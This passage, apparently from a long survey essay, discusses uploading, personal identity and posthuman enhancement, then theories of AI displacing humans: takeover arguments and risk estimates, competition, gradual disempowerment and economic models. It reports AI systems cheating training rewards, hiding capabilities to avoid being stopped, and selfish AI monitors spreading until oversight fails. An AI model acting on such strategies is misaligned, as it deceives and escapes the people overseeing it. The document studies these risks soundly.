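Turner and Schneider describe a possible experiment in which surgeons would replace brain tissue responsible for consciousness with chips, and patients would report whether anything had gone missing. Their reports would expose a bad chip. But a chip that copied the tissue's behaviour perfectly would produce the same reports whether or not the patient still felt anything, so a patient's saying "I feel fine" could not confirm Chalmers's conclusion.

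In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider suggests that if chips cannot support consciousness, consciousness might limit how far humans can be enhanced. Machines could go past that limit, so the most intelligent beings on Earth might not be conscious.

### Replacing one per cent at a time

Suppose that chips can support consciousness, and that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with chips every month for 100 months. Dave surely survives the first month. If he also survives each of the others, he survives the whole procedure. Anyone who disagrees has to say which month killed him, and ultimately which neuron's replacement did, even though people lose neurons all the time without dying.

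Weir (2024) has a good answer to this in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego, so surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the last. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, would do what neurons do. But saying that this keeps Dave alive assumes that function preserves a person, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

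Chalmers also expects that friends and family would come to accept the finished upload as Dave. Weir replies that they would accept any good replica. He is also not persuaded by the argument from an unbroken stream of consciousness, because experience could continue at every moment without all of it belonging to one person.

Chalmers's best point may be that brains already replace their own matter over the years, so if gradual replacement kills people, ordinary life may too. A bodily theorist can reply that a brain is still a living brain after renewing its molecules, but no living brain remains once the last neuron is gone. Still, anyone who thinks Dave dies has to accept that his death happens on no particular day and that neither he nor his doctors could notice it.

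Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over hours, minutes, or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is destructive uploading. Wiley and Koene (2018), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, also argue that the two methods are equivalent for identity. Kurzweil, in *Who am I + What am I*, calls them "entirely equivalent" too, but he reasons from copying to gradual replacement. A copy of him is not him, so copying him and destroying the original would end his existence, and gradual replacement has the same result. He nevertheless remained a patternist. The equivalence therefore leaves open whether both methods preserve the person or neither does.

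There is also an argument for Kurzweil's starting point. While Dave's brain is alive, it seems natural to say that the upload is someone else, and it seems odd that destroying the brain could turn the upload into Dave. Someone who accepts this can still trust the gradual method by holding that the intermediate stages preserve his identity. A ship stays the same ship when its crew replaces the planks over several years, even though a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

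Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and says he would be happy to undergo it. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but would hesitate to undergo it.

### The man left in the scanner

Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to argue against merging. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but then a doctor tells him he can come out. The android has his memories and will have his possessions, while Jake still has the tumour and is sent by the company to a colony on the Moon to live out his days.

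Jake and the android have the same pattern, so according to patternism both are Jake. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person. One remedy is to also require that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, as Jake does when he leaves the laboratory and boards the spaceship. The android appears somewhere else, so it does not meet this requirement. Under this requirement, uploading can kill the person who undergoes it, and only people who wanted a replacement for themselves would choose it.

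This is a strong objection to patternism as a complete theory, and to any company that sells copying as immortality. It is weaker against merging, because someone who adds implants to a living brain leaves nobody behind in a scanner and follows an unbroken path through space. Replacement inside the skull also seems to pass the test. A harder case is a product like "Merge", an imaginary bundle in Turner and Schneider's chapter that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

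Turner and Schneider also reject the idea that the mind is a program, because programs are abstract, like equations, and exist at no particular place or time, whereas minds cause things to happen. A patternist could answer that a person is the running of the program, which happens in a particular machine and uses electricity. But two machines running the same program are two separate events, so the patternist would still have to explain how Jake and the android could be the same person.

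Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" because the theories disagree and no behaviour could show which is right. They say regulators should make sellers explain the dispute about identity to customers, much as patients receive counselling before genetic tests. They also provisionally prefer biological enhancements to chips that replace brain tissue. This is sensible advice for a healthy person, who would be risking their life on a disputed theory. It is less persuasive for someone about to die, who would lose very little if the theory turned out to be wrong.

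Walker concedes more in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. He accepts that uploading loses the particular individual, or "token", but says it preserves the type, as a novel survives when one copy burns. He thinks this may be worth the loss. The original Jake, who goes to the Moon, might disagree.

### Whether identity matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that whether the later person will be you is the wrong thing to worry about. Weir applies his reasoning to uploading. Suppose a technician uploads you to one computer, and this counts as survival. If the technician then makes a second upload, the rule against branching implies that you no longer exist, even though the first upload hasn't changed. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?"

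He concluded that we have reason to care about psychological continuity, which both uploads have, rather than identity itself. On this view, a person's survival is like a nation's. Historians can work out how much of England's population, territory and culture carried on after 1066. Once they know that, the only question left is whether to use the phrase "same nation" for what continued.

Weir thinks this ruins the transhumanists' case, though they might welcome it. They argue that uploading works because a person is just a pattern, and that people should want it because death is a terrible loss and uploaded people will be there to enjoy what comes instead. If Parfit is right, the first argument undermines the second. He thought continuity deserves only modest concern, and less as the connections weaken. He wrote that on this view "my death seems to disappear".

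The philosopher Ernest Sosa replied to Parfit that someone who values cubes, and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces, should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. In the same way, people who learn that identity is continuity should value continuity as much as they valued identity. Weir instead compares the discovery to learning that amethyst, which you prized for its magical power to prevent drunkenness, is ordinary violet quartz, in which case you would be right to value it less. Mark Johnston, another critic of Parfit, allows that identity may not matter in bizarre cases but says that it still does in normal life. Weir points out that transhumanists want to bring about those bizarre cases.

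Weir's amethyst is the better comparison if most people's concern for their future rests on a belief in something like a soul. But if Parfit is right about identity, his view applies to a night's sleep as well as to uploading, because only continuity links today's person to tomorrow's. Someone who accepts this and still wants to wake up tomorrow has as much reason to want an upload that preserves their mind equally well.

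This reply can't justify a drastic change. If continuity is what matters, people should choose the enhancements that alter them least, because those preserve the most continuity. Weir reaches the same conclusion for people who believe that identity depends on a further fact, such as a soul. They can't track a soul, and he doubts that a superintelligence could do it for them, so their safest course is to change very little.

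### Whether a posthuman life would be worth having

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) counts a being as posthuman if even one of its general capacities is far beyond the human range. The three capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking, and enjoying life and responding well to it. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be very good for them. He sets aside cost, risk and effects on society.

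Much of his case is a story told in the second person. At first you feel stronger, concentrate better and hear layers in music that you had missed. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play in a jazz band and write a novel. By your 170th birthday, you listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and you speak a language that can express thoughts no unenhanced human could have.

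Bostrom calls this a conservative extension of values people already hold. In a survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when asked whether reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said it would. He suspects that people want longer lives than they admit, and that most would take a pill that reliably kept them young.

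He may be right about the pill, but a hundred healthy years is within the human range, and Bostrom concedes that wanting a longer healthy life is not the same as wanting to become posthuman. The philosopher Nicholas Agar bases his case on that distinction. He supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to or near levels currently possible for humans, and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes his benchmarks in a critique: Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

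Agar holds that experiences can have value for one species and none for another, and that humans should judge enhancement by human standards. He argues that radical enhancement would change people so much that they would care far less about what they had rightly treasured. They might be glad afterwards, but that would be weak evidence that the change was good, because it would also have altered the standards they judged by.

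In Bostrom's own story, for example, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends early on, while your abilities are still within the human range. Your new friends share interests that you now think matter more. Bostrom presents this as an improvement. Your old friends might disagree, and so might your earlier self, who enjoyed their company. In *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, a reprint of the essay, Bostrom (2013) lists commitments to particular people and projects among the reasons for doubt that he tries to answer.

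Blackford replies that human values do not include a rule against changing them. Children want to grow up, although they can sense that adults care about different things. People become parents or soldiers knowing that it will change them. Resenting human limits may also be part of human nature, in which case Agar's human standards would favour some radical enhancement.

Blackford concedes that a medical student can watch doctors at work, whereas nobody has ever met a radically enhanced person, so no one could tell the first volunteers what to expect. He therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancements, with pauses to assess the results.

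But the people taking stock would already have changed. Each generation might approve the next small step by its own standards, until a later one arrived somewhere the first would have refused to go. Dave's hundred months follow the same pattern. Blackford would not be alarmed, since he thinks that if our ancestors had seen them coming, they might have blocked many changes we are now glad of, such as the weakening of sexual taboos.

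### A mind that has to grow

Bostrom's story stops at age 170, but Vinge considered immortality. He doubted that a mind that kept growing would feel much for the person it had once been. Yet he thought an immortal mind would have to keep growing, because one with a fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

Some philosophers would question whether a mind that lives forever has to grow. Richard Momeyer, cited in Blackford's discussion of boredom and immortality, argues that repetition need not be tedious, because desires such as hunger renew themselves. A person of fixed ability might enjoy breakfast for ten thousand years. But that person would still be living a human life, though a very long one, and would be no better able to keep up with superintelligence.

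If the mind does grow, Chalmers thinks the original person can survive, provided that the changes come one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Vinge's later being need not forget anything, but its first life would become a smaller part of it. Eighty human years would make up about 1% of a life of eight thousand. This being is still you on a theory that counts an unbroken chain of such stages as survival, but on Parfit's view of what matters, you might have very little reason to care about it.

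Vinge also expected parts of a self to be copied and merged with others, and self-awareness to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He wondered whether the bandwidth of a connection might one day mark where one self ends and another begins. Whether such a mind is still the original person may have no definite answer.

### Merger or replacement

If a bodily theory of personal identity is true and a merged mind eventually gives up its brain, the person has died and left a successor with their memories. An AI that replaced humanity would also be a successor, and the merged one would differ mainly in how much it had inherited. Supporters of merger could still argue that the merged mind was a better successor, but they would have to base this on what it was like and how it treated people, not on a claim that it was us. The philosopher Émile Torres goes further and calls merger a form of extinction.

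If psychological continuity is enough for survival, merger is still very different from replacement, because the people who merged would live to see the result. On Parfit's view, the difference is a matter of degree. A slow merger that kept someone's memories and attachments would be much better than replacement by a stranger, but one that rebuilt their mind within a year might be only slightly better.

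The theories disagree least about small changes. Almost everyone would agree that a patient who gets a memory implant is still the same person, and Agar has no objection to making people as clever as Einstein. But keeping up with superintelligence would take far larger enhancements, and in the long run would probably mean losing the biological brain. The theories disagree about who, if anyone, would survive the enhancements that might be large enough.

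## Theories of how humans could be displaced by AI

AI might end human control before people get the chance to merge with it, a possibility that the dispute over who would survive a merger leaves out. Theorists have described several ways this could happen. In a takeover, AI systems seize power. People could also lose ground to competitors that grow faster, or live under institutions that gradually stop needing them. Enhancement would help more in some of these cases than in others, since an implant that kept someone employable would be little use against a hostile superintelligence.

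### Takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that takeover is what we should expect if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody chooses the goals that come out of this process.
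2. Those goals will have some connection to what the developers rewarded, but will come apart from it in new circumstances. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and their descendants now buy sweeteners with no calories.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
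5. It would then have other uses for the land, matter and energy that people need to live.

They add that developers could not learn from their mistakes in the usual way, because safety methods that work on AI too weak to take over would have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Soares suggested thinking of these systems as strange alien organisms rather than traditional computer programs.

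The outcome for humans depends heavily on how far an AI's goals depart from those its developers intended. An AI that cared slightly about people, among many other things, might leave them a tiny share of a vast economy, and they could live very comfortably on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely, because keeping people healthy and free would hardly ever be the best way to satisfy strange preferences. Their claim covers the whole range of goals that training might produce, which nobody knows well.

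Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, contrast this view with a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its builders could control it.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to a transcript posted by the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He fears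 that training rewards high scores in ways that encourage AI systems to cheat, and that AI will soon speed up its own development. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that in four years there could be billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything.

Christiano's estimates concern different events, so they are easy to confuse. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats figures he gave in September. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports a more recent estimate in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

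| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 year | 1 in 3 |
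| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Over 10% |

The 50% figure is higher than the 15% because it assumes that developers take the most reckless course, which Christiano expects them to avoid. He has become more worried, though. According to Infobae, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at 50% two months before the lectures and at about two thirds when he gave them. He says he has no quantitative model for these estimates and that all such numbers are subjective opinions. Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within ten years a reasonable estimate. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons more dangerous, but sees no credible path to extinction in the near term.

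These figures show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not whether the worry is justified. Anyone who doubts that AI systems will have goals at odds with ours, or that they could prevail over us, has no reason to accept the figures.

### Competition

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to displace humans and looked forward to it. He regarded the machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988) he drew on a theory about the origin of life, in which simple crystals that copied themselves served as scaffolding for organic molecules, which then copied themselves better and no longer needed the crystals. Moravec thought human culture would likewise stop needing the human bodies and brains that had always carried it, because machines that could maintain and improve themselves would carry it further without us.

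Moravec thought people could join their successors through gradual uploading, but he warned that they would still have competitors. To keep up, they would have to discard parts of themselves and take on new ones.

In one scenario from Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better, until nothing conscious is left. In another, the minds stay conscious but give up play, art, love and conversation, because minds that spend all their time on profitable work outgrow the rest. Neither scenario involves an attack. Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, which could tax the minds that only work and subsidise the others. It would have to exist before those minds became too strong to tax, and nobody could vote it out if it governed badly.

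Hanson gave the most detailed picture of such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" (short for "emulation") is an upload. Because copying one costs little, employers can make as many copies of the best workers as they like, and wages fall almost to the cost of running the hardware. Hanson expected the economy to double every month or so, and most ems to be copies of a few hundred people. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living by working. Those who owned shares or land would get rich very quickly, and the others would depend on charity.

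Ems remember human childhoods and have human feelings, so in Hanson's scenario enhanced humans displace other humans. Vinge's fear about amplified people would come true even if none of them were cruel. For someone who owned nothing and did not upload, it would make little practical difference that the new rulers of the economy had human minds.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. He predicted that companies and armies that delegate more to AI will outcompete cautious ones, and that AI systems that are good at securing their own spread will become more common, even if no developer wants that.

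In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when selection might favour AI that helps people. In their model, aligned systems spend some of their resources on serving humans, while self-directed systems spend everything on copying themselves. Helping makes humans better off, which benefits every AI lineage, including those that contribute nothing, so selection should favour the self-directed systems.

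AI systems that help people can survive if AI systems sometimes fail together, because they share software or infrastructure, and if people then repair the ones that served them well. In that case, helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but protects it when many systems fail at once.

Helping humans works as insurance for AI only if people can tell which systems helped and AI needs people for repairs. Either condition can fail, since AI may learn to repair itself and people may leave the checking to their neighbours. Selection may also favour some help, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking. In the model, however, AI that could not repair itself at all could not wipe out humans, because it declined along with them.

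In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao ran the same starting conditions through 1,000 random sequences of failures, and humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of them. That percentage depends on the settings, so it is not a forecast, but the simulations show that early luck could decide the outcome. If failures hold AI back at first, people have time to grow, their repairs become more valuable, and AI has more reason to stay helpful.

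### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control even if every AI system does what its user asks. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people in order to function. This need accounts for much of the benefit, but it has gone unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

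People buy coffee with money they mostly earn by working, and other people grow, ship and brew it to earn money too. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Employers and students also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to master, so human abilities start to decline before AI has fully replaced them.

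Culture has also depended on people, because ideas, customs and stories spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. Once AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring it out in systems from other companies.

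Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and obey most laws without being forced. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. This gives rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed its territory with machines would have much less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens.

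Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another, such as the state to protect people from the economy, can make people more dependent. If the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens who used to fund the government now rely on it for their income. If the state protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read and believe. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people.

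Disempowerment might be relative, with people living well but influencing less and less of what happens. It might also be absolute, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people struggle to afford necessities.

The account is persuasive about incentives but less so about how completely they would prevail. Norway remained a democracy after becoming an oil state because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. Elections could stop mattering without being abolished, but no one has shown that this must happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for permanent disempowerment, which more automation does not meet by itself. People must lose both their influence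 over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it.

Enhancement is a better answer to gradual disempowerment than to takeover. If enhanced people could do work that AI could not do as cheaply, companies and governments would still need them, and the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe would not start. How long that lasted would depend on whether enhancement kept pace with AI.

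### A worked example of unequal growth

Suppose that human-run activity starts with 99% of all resources and grows by 3% a year, while AI-run activity starts with 1% and grows by 30%. The ratio of AI-run to human-run activity then grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, every year. The two are equal once the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln (1.30/1.03), or about 20 years, and AI-run activity has 99% of resources after about 40 years.

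Now suppose that merging with machines raises human growth.

| Human growth per year | AI growth per year | Years until equal | Years until AI holds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 20 | 39 |
| 15% | 30% | 37 | 75 |
| 25% | 30% | 117 | 234 |
| 29% | 30% | 595 | 1,190 |
| 30% | 30% | Never | Never |

Merger therefore delays displacement unless it closes the gap entirely. Even a small difference would eventually displace people if it lasted, just as it would shrink the biological share of a merged mind. People would keep their 99% if merger closed the gap at once, about half if it took 20 years, and about 1% if it took 40.

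The growth rates are assumptions. No one has measured a rate for "AI-run activity", and the larger figures can't hold for long. Growth of 25% a year for 117 years would multiply humans' resources more than 200 billion times, so growth would hit physical limits long before the two sides were equal. The example does show that starting with nearly all the resources offers humans little protection. If AI began with 0.1% instead of 1%, equality would come only ten years later.

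Humans could also grow wealthier while their share falls. During the 39 years in which that share drops from 99% to 1%, the resources they hold more than triple. People could be far richer than their grandparents and still have almost no say over what most of the world's factories and computers do.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems control their own earnings and accumulate machines alongside humans, while respecting human property. The human share still tends to zero because the AI economy grows faster. They warn that the two economies might eventually conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that AI might then stop respecting property.

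*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economy in which AI agents divert some output to expanding their own operations, and nobody checks what they are doing. If the diverted part grows faster than productivity, the economy appears to be booming while less and less is left for people or for maintaining equipment. The model suggests that this would end in a sudden crash rather than a slow decline.

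Models like these can show what follows from their assumptions, but sometimes an assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) derives a complete collapse of human economic power from the assumption that wages fall exponentially as AI labour increases. Most of the models also treat humans and AI as separate groups. This leaves out much of what Singularitarians hope for, because a person who merged with AI would belong partly to both.

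### Owning the machines

The most obvious reply to the growth example is that people may own the companies AI runs, in which case fast growth makes them richer. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that unemployed humans would live off what they own, as many retired people already do.

Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Ownership is already more unequal than income in the United States. They give Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for public shareholdings. They therefore favour giving everyone a stake in physical capital that they cannot sell, or taxing the capital and paying everyone an income.

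These policies would address poverty, but ownership gives control only if owners can still direct what they own. A shareholder who can't follow what a company's AI managers are doing may receive dividends for years without being able to change anything. Growiec and colleagues assume throughout their policy analysis that AI has not taken over. And, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the state can stop the payments it makes.

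### Comparative advantage and its limits

Another reply from economists goes back to David Ricardo. Suppose that in an hour one computer can translate 1,000 pages or answer 100 letters, while a person can translate two pages or answer two letters. The computer is better at both, but it gives up ten pages of translation for each letter it answers, while the person gives up only one. The person and the computer's owner both gain if the person answers letters and the computer translates. So there can be work for people even when AI is better at everything.

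The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much the work pays. The computer could answer the two letters a person answers in an hour in 72 seconds, so nobody will pay the person more per hour than 72 seconds of computer time is worth. If an hour of computer time is worth $10,000, that limit is $200, and answering letters is a good job. If computers become so plentiful that an hour costs $10, the limit falls to 20 cents.

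*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. As computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. Some work may stay with humans. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks much of it will never be automated because it matters too little for growth to justify the computing power. A person who keeps such a job could still have no bargaining power.

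*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a less bleak scenario. Moravec noticed that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are very hard for machines. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people may keep doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income. This would no longer hold if robots became good enough at those tasks.

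High wages during the transition to AGI would not be a reliable guide to later wages. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), found that wages can stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital, then drop steeply once automation passes a threshold, even though some tasks remain for humans.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long trade could keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people would need only a tenth of them to live as they used to. An AI that cared nothing for people would leave them that tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without their help. Comparative advantage guarantees that people add something to output, but not that they add as much as they need.

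People may not even be paid for what they do add. If many groups can supply the same help, they underbid one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Mohseni gives the example of horses, whose help stopped being worth the cost of keeping them. Americans kept far fewer horses and mules once they had tractors and motor vehicles.

The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, defends the argument from comparative advantage by saying that the amount of AI is limited, so its time will stay expensive. He allows an exception if people can turn energy into more computing, because using energy that way might then be more profitable than using it to keep humans alive. This exception matters because companies are already building power plants and data centres together.

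### Law, leverage and coordination

The law could protect people whose work nobody needs, as it already protects children and pensioners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on holding AI agents liable for harm, notes that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would remain effective, because politicians might depend on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law. Institutions can restrain a stronger party by penalizing misconduct, but a penalty that is serious for today's AI could be trivial for a much more productive one. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on that AI's goodwill. Building the restraint into the AI itself is a form of alignment.

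Once an AI neither needs people nor is threatened by them, it would keep sharing resources only out of concern for them. Mohseni represents this concern as the weight α that an AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goals. For people to be as well off as before AI, α must be at least κx/(κx + b), where κ is what the AI can produce from each unit of resources, x is the share of resources that people need, and b is their welfare before AI. In the example where people need a tenth of the resources, b is about 0.63, so α must be at least 0.61 when κ is 10 and at least 0.99 when κ is 1,000. These values depend on arbitrary units, so the trend is more important than the exact numbers. The required α rises with κ because a more capable AI gives up more output for each unit of resources it leaves to people.

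The trend need not hold, because the minimum would stay where it was if technology reduced what people need as quickly as it raised what AI could produce. An AI whose goals could be fully satisfied would also have less reason to take anything. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher whose argument Mohseni cites, thinks an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people might then keep what they have. His pessimism depends on AI having goals that can always use more resources, which is also a premise of the argument for takeover.

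A merged humanity might avoid the outcome the model predicts if merging made human and AI goals the same, making α equal to 1. If the goals stayed separate, enhancement would help only by giving people something to offer that AI could not get elsewhere, or a way to harm its interests.

Competition makes it harder for AI systems to keep any concern for people. An AI that gives people a tenth of its resources grows more slowly than one that gives nothing. In Mohseni's model, monitors have to cancel this advantage by catching selfish systems and penalising them. If those caught lose everything, monitors need to catch at least 10% of selfish systems. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, selfish ones may spread among them until too few honest monitors remain. If monitors would catch half of all offenders when all monitors are honest, the tipping point comes when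 selfish systems make up 80% of the population.

People could also coordinate by refusing to trade with AI. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a game with two humans and an AI, in which the AI does best by spending all its money on its own services. Money that one human pays the other may come back, but money paid to the AI never does. The humans therefore do better in the long run by not buying from the AI, even when it offers the better deal. With only two humans, each can see the harm in sending money away. In an economy of billions, a single buyer gets the whole benefit of the better deal and bears almost none of the loss, so a law or a very strong custom would be needed to sustain a boycott.

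Stopping the development of more capable AI is the strongest form of coordination, and Mohseni's model shows why people might choose it even when everyone could gain from continuing. AI that will be much stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may prefer to stop while they still can. But a rule of stopping whenever AI becomes too capable gives capable systems a reason to hide their abilities, including well-meaning systems that value being allowed to continue. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms now, while people still have bargaining power. Any such arrangement would have to hold even if AI could later outthink whoever enforced it.

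## Forecasts from trend lines and expert surveys

People need time to bind AI to fair terms or to enhance themselves enough to keep up with it. Singularitarians have mostly used trend lines to estimate how much time is left. They measure how fast a technology has improved and assume it will keep improving at the same rate. Surveys of AI researchers usually give later dates.

### The law of accelerating returns

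Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) states this law as the claim that basic measures of information technology, such as how much computing a dollar buys, grow exponentially and predictably, regardless of war or the state of the economy.

Each individual technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argues that these limits push researchers to find a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, for example, transistors replaced them, and integrated circuits followed. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, describes only integrated circuits, the fifth technology in a series that he traces back to the machines used in the 1890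 US census.

If each technology makes computing about a thousand times cheaper over 20 years before the next one replaces it, the trend line through the successive S-curves is P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T). Here P₀ is the amount of computing a dollar buys at the start, t is the number of years since then, and T is the doubling time, which is two years in this example. If T were one year, a dollar would buy about a thousand times as much computing after ten years and about a million times as much after twenty. Kurzweil thinks T shrinks over time because engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones.

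The formula works only if each successor technology arrives on time. If one came ten years late, the line would be nearly flat for that decade. Kurzweil cites more than a century of successors that did arrive, but five technologies are a small sample. The blogger Dan Luu objects that Kurzweil studied the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it. Chip engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

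The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curve will level off. The two shapes look alike until the S-curve levels off. Fitting an S-curve too early can also mislead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that Modis expected internet use to stabilise at about 72% of the population, but the US figure is now around 92%.

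Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045. Cheaper computing is directly relevant to the first forecast, though someone still has to write software that uses it well. The second depends on microscopic robots that can work inside a living brain, and the trend in computing prices does not measure progress on those.

Kurzweil restricts his law of accelerating returns to information technologies. Razors went from one blade to two and then four, for example, but he does not count that as an exponential trend. He argues that the law now applies to the body because medicine has become an information technology. Scientists can now read genomes, design treatments on computers and test them in simulations. By his figures, the cost of reading each unit of DNA halved every year from 1990. But reading DNA is the part of medicine that most resembles computing.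 A cheaper chip does not help a robot get through a capillary without blocking it, or stay attached to a neuron for decades without damaging it. Engineers have to solve those problems in living tissue, where a trial takes as long as the body takes to respond.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained, by his count, 147 predictions for 2009. In 2010 he marked 115 of them as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years, for a combined 86%. He marked 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. He was still quoting the 86% figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a wrong prediction.

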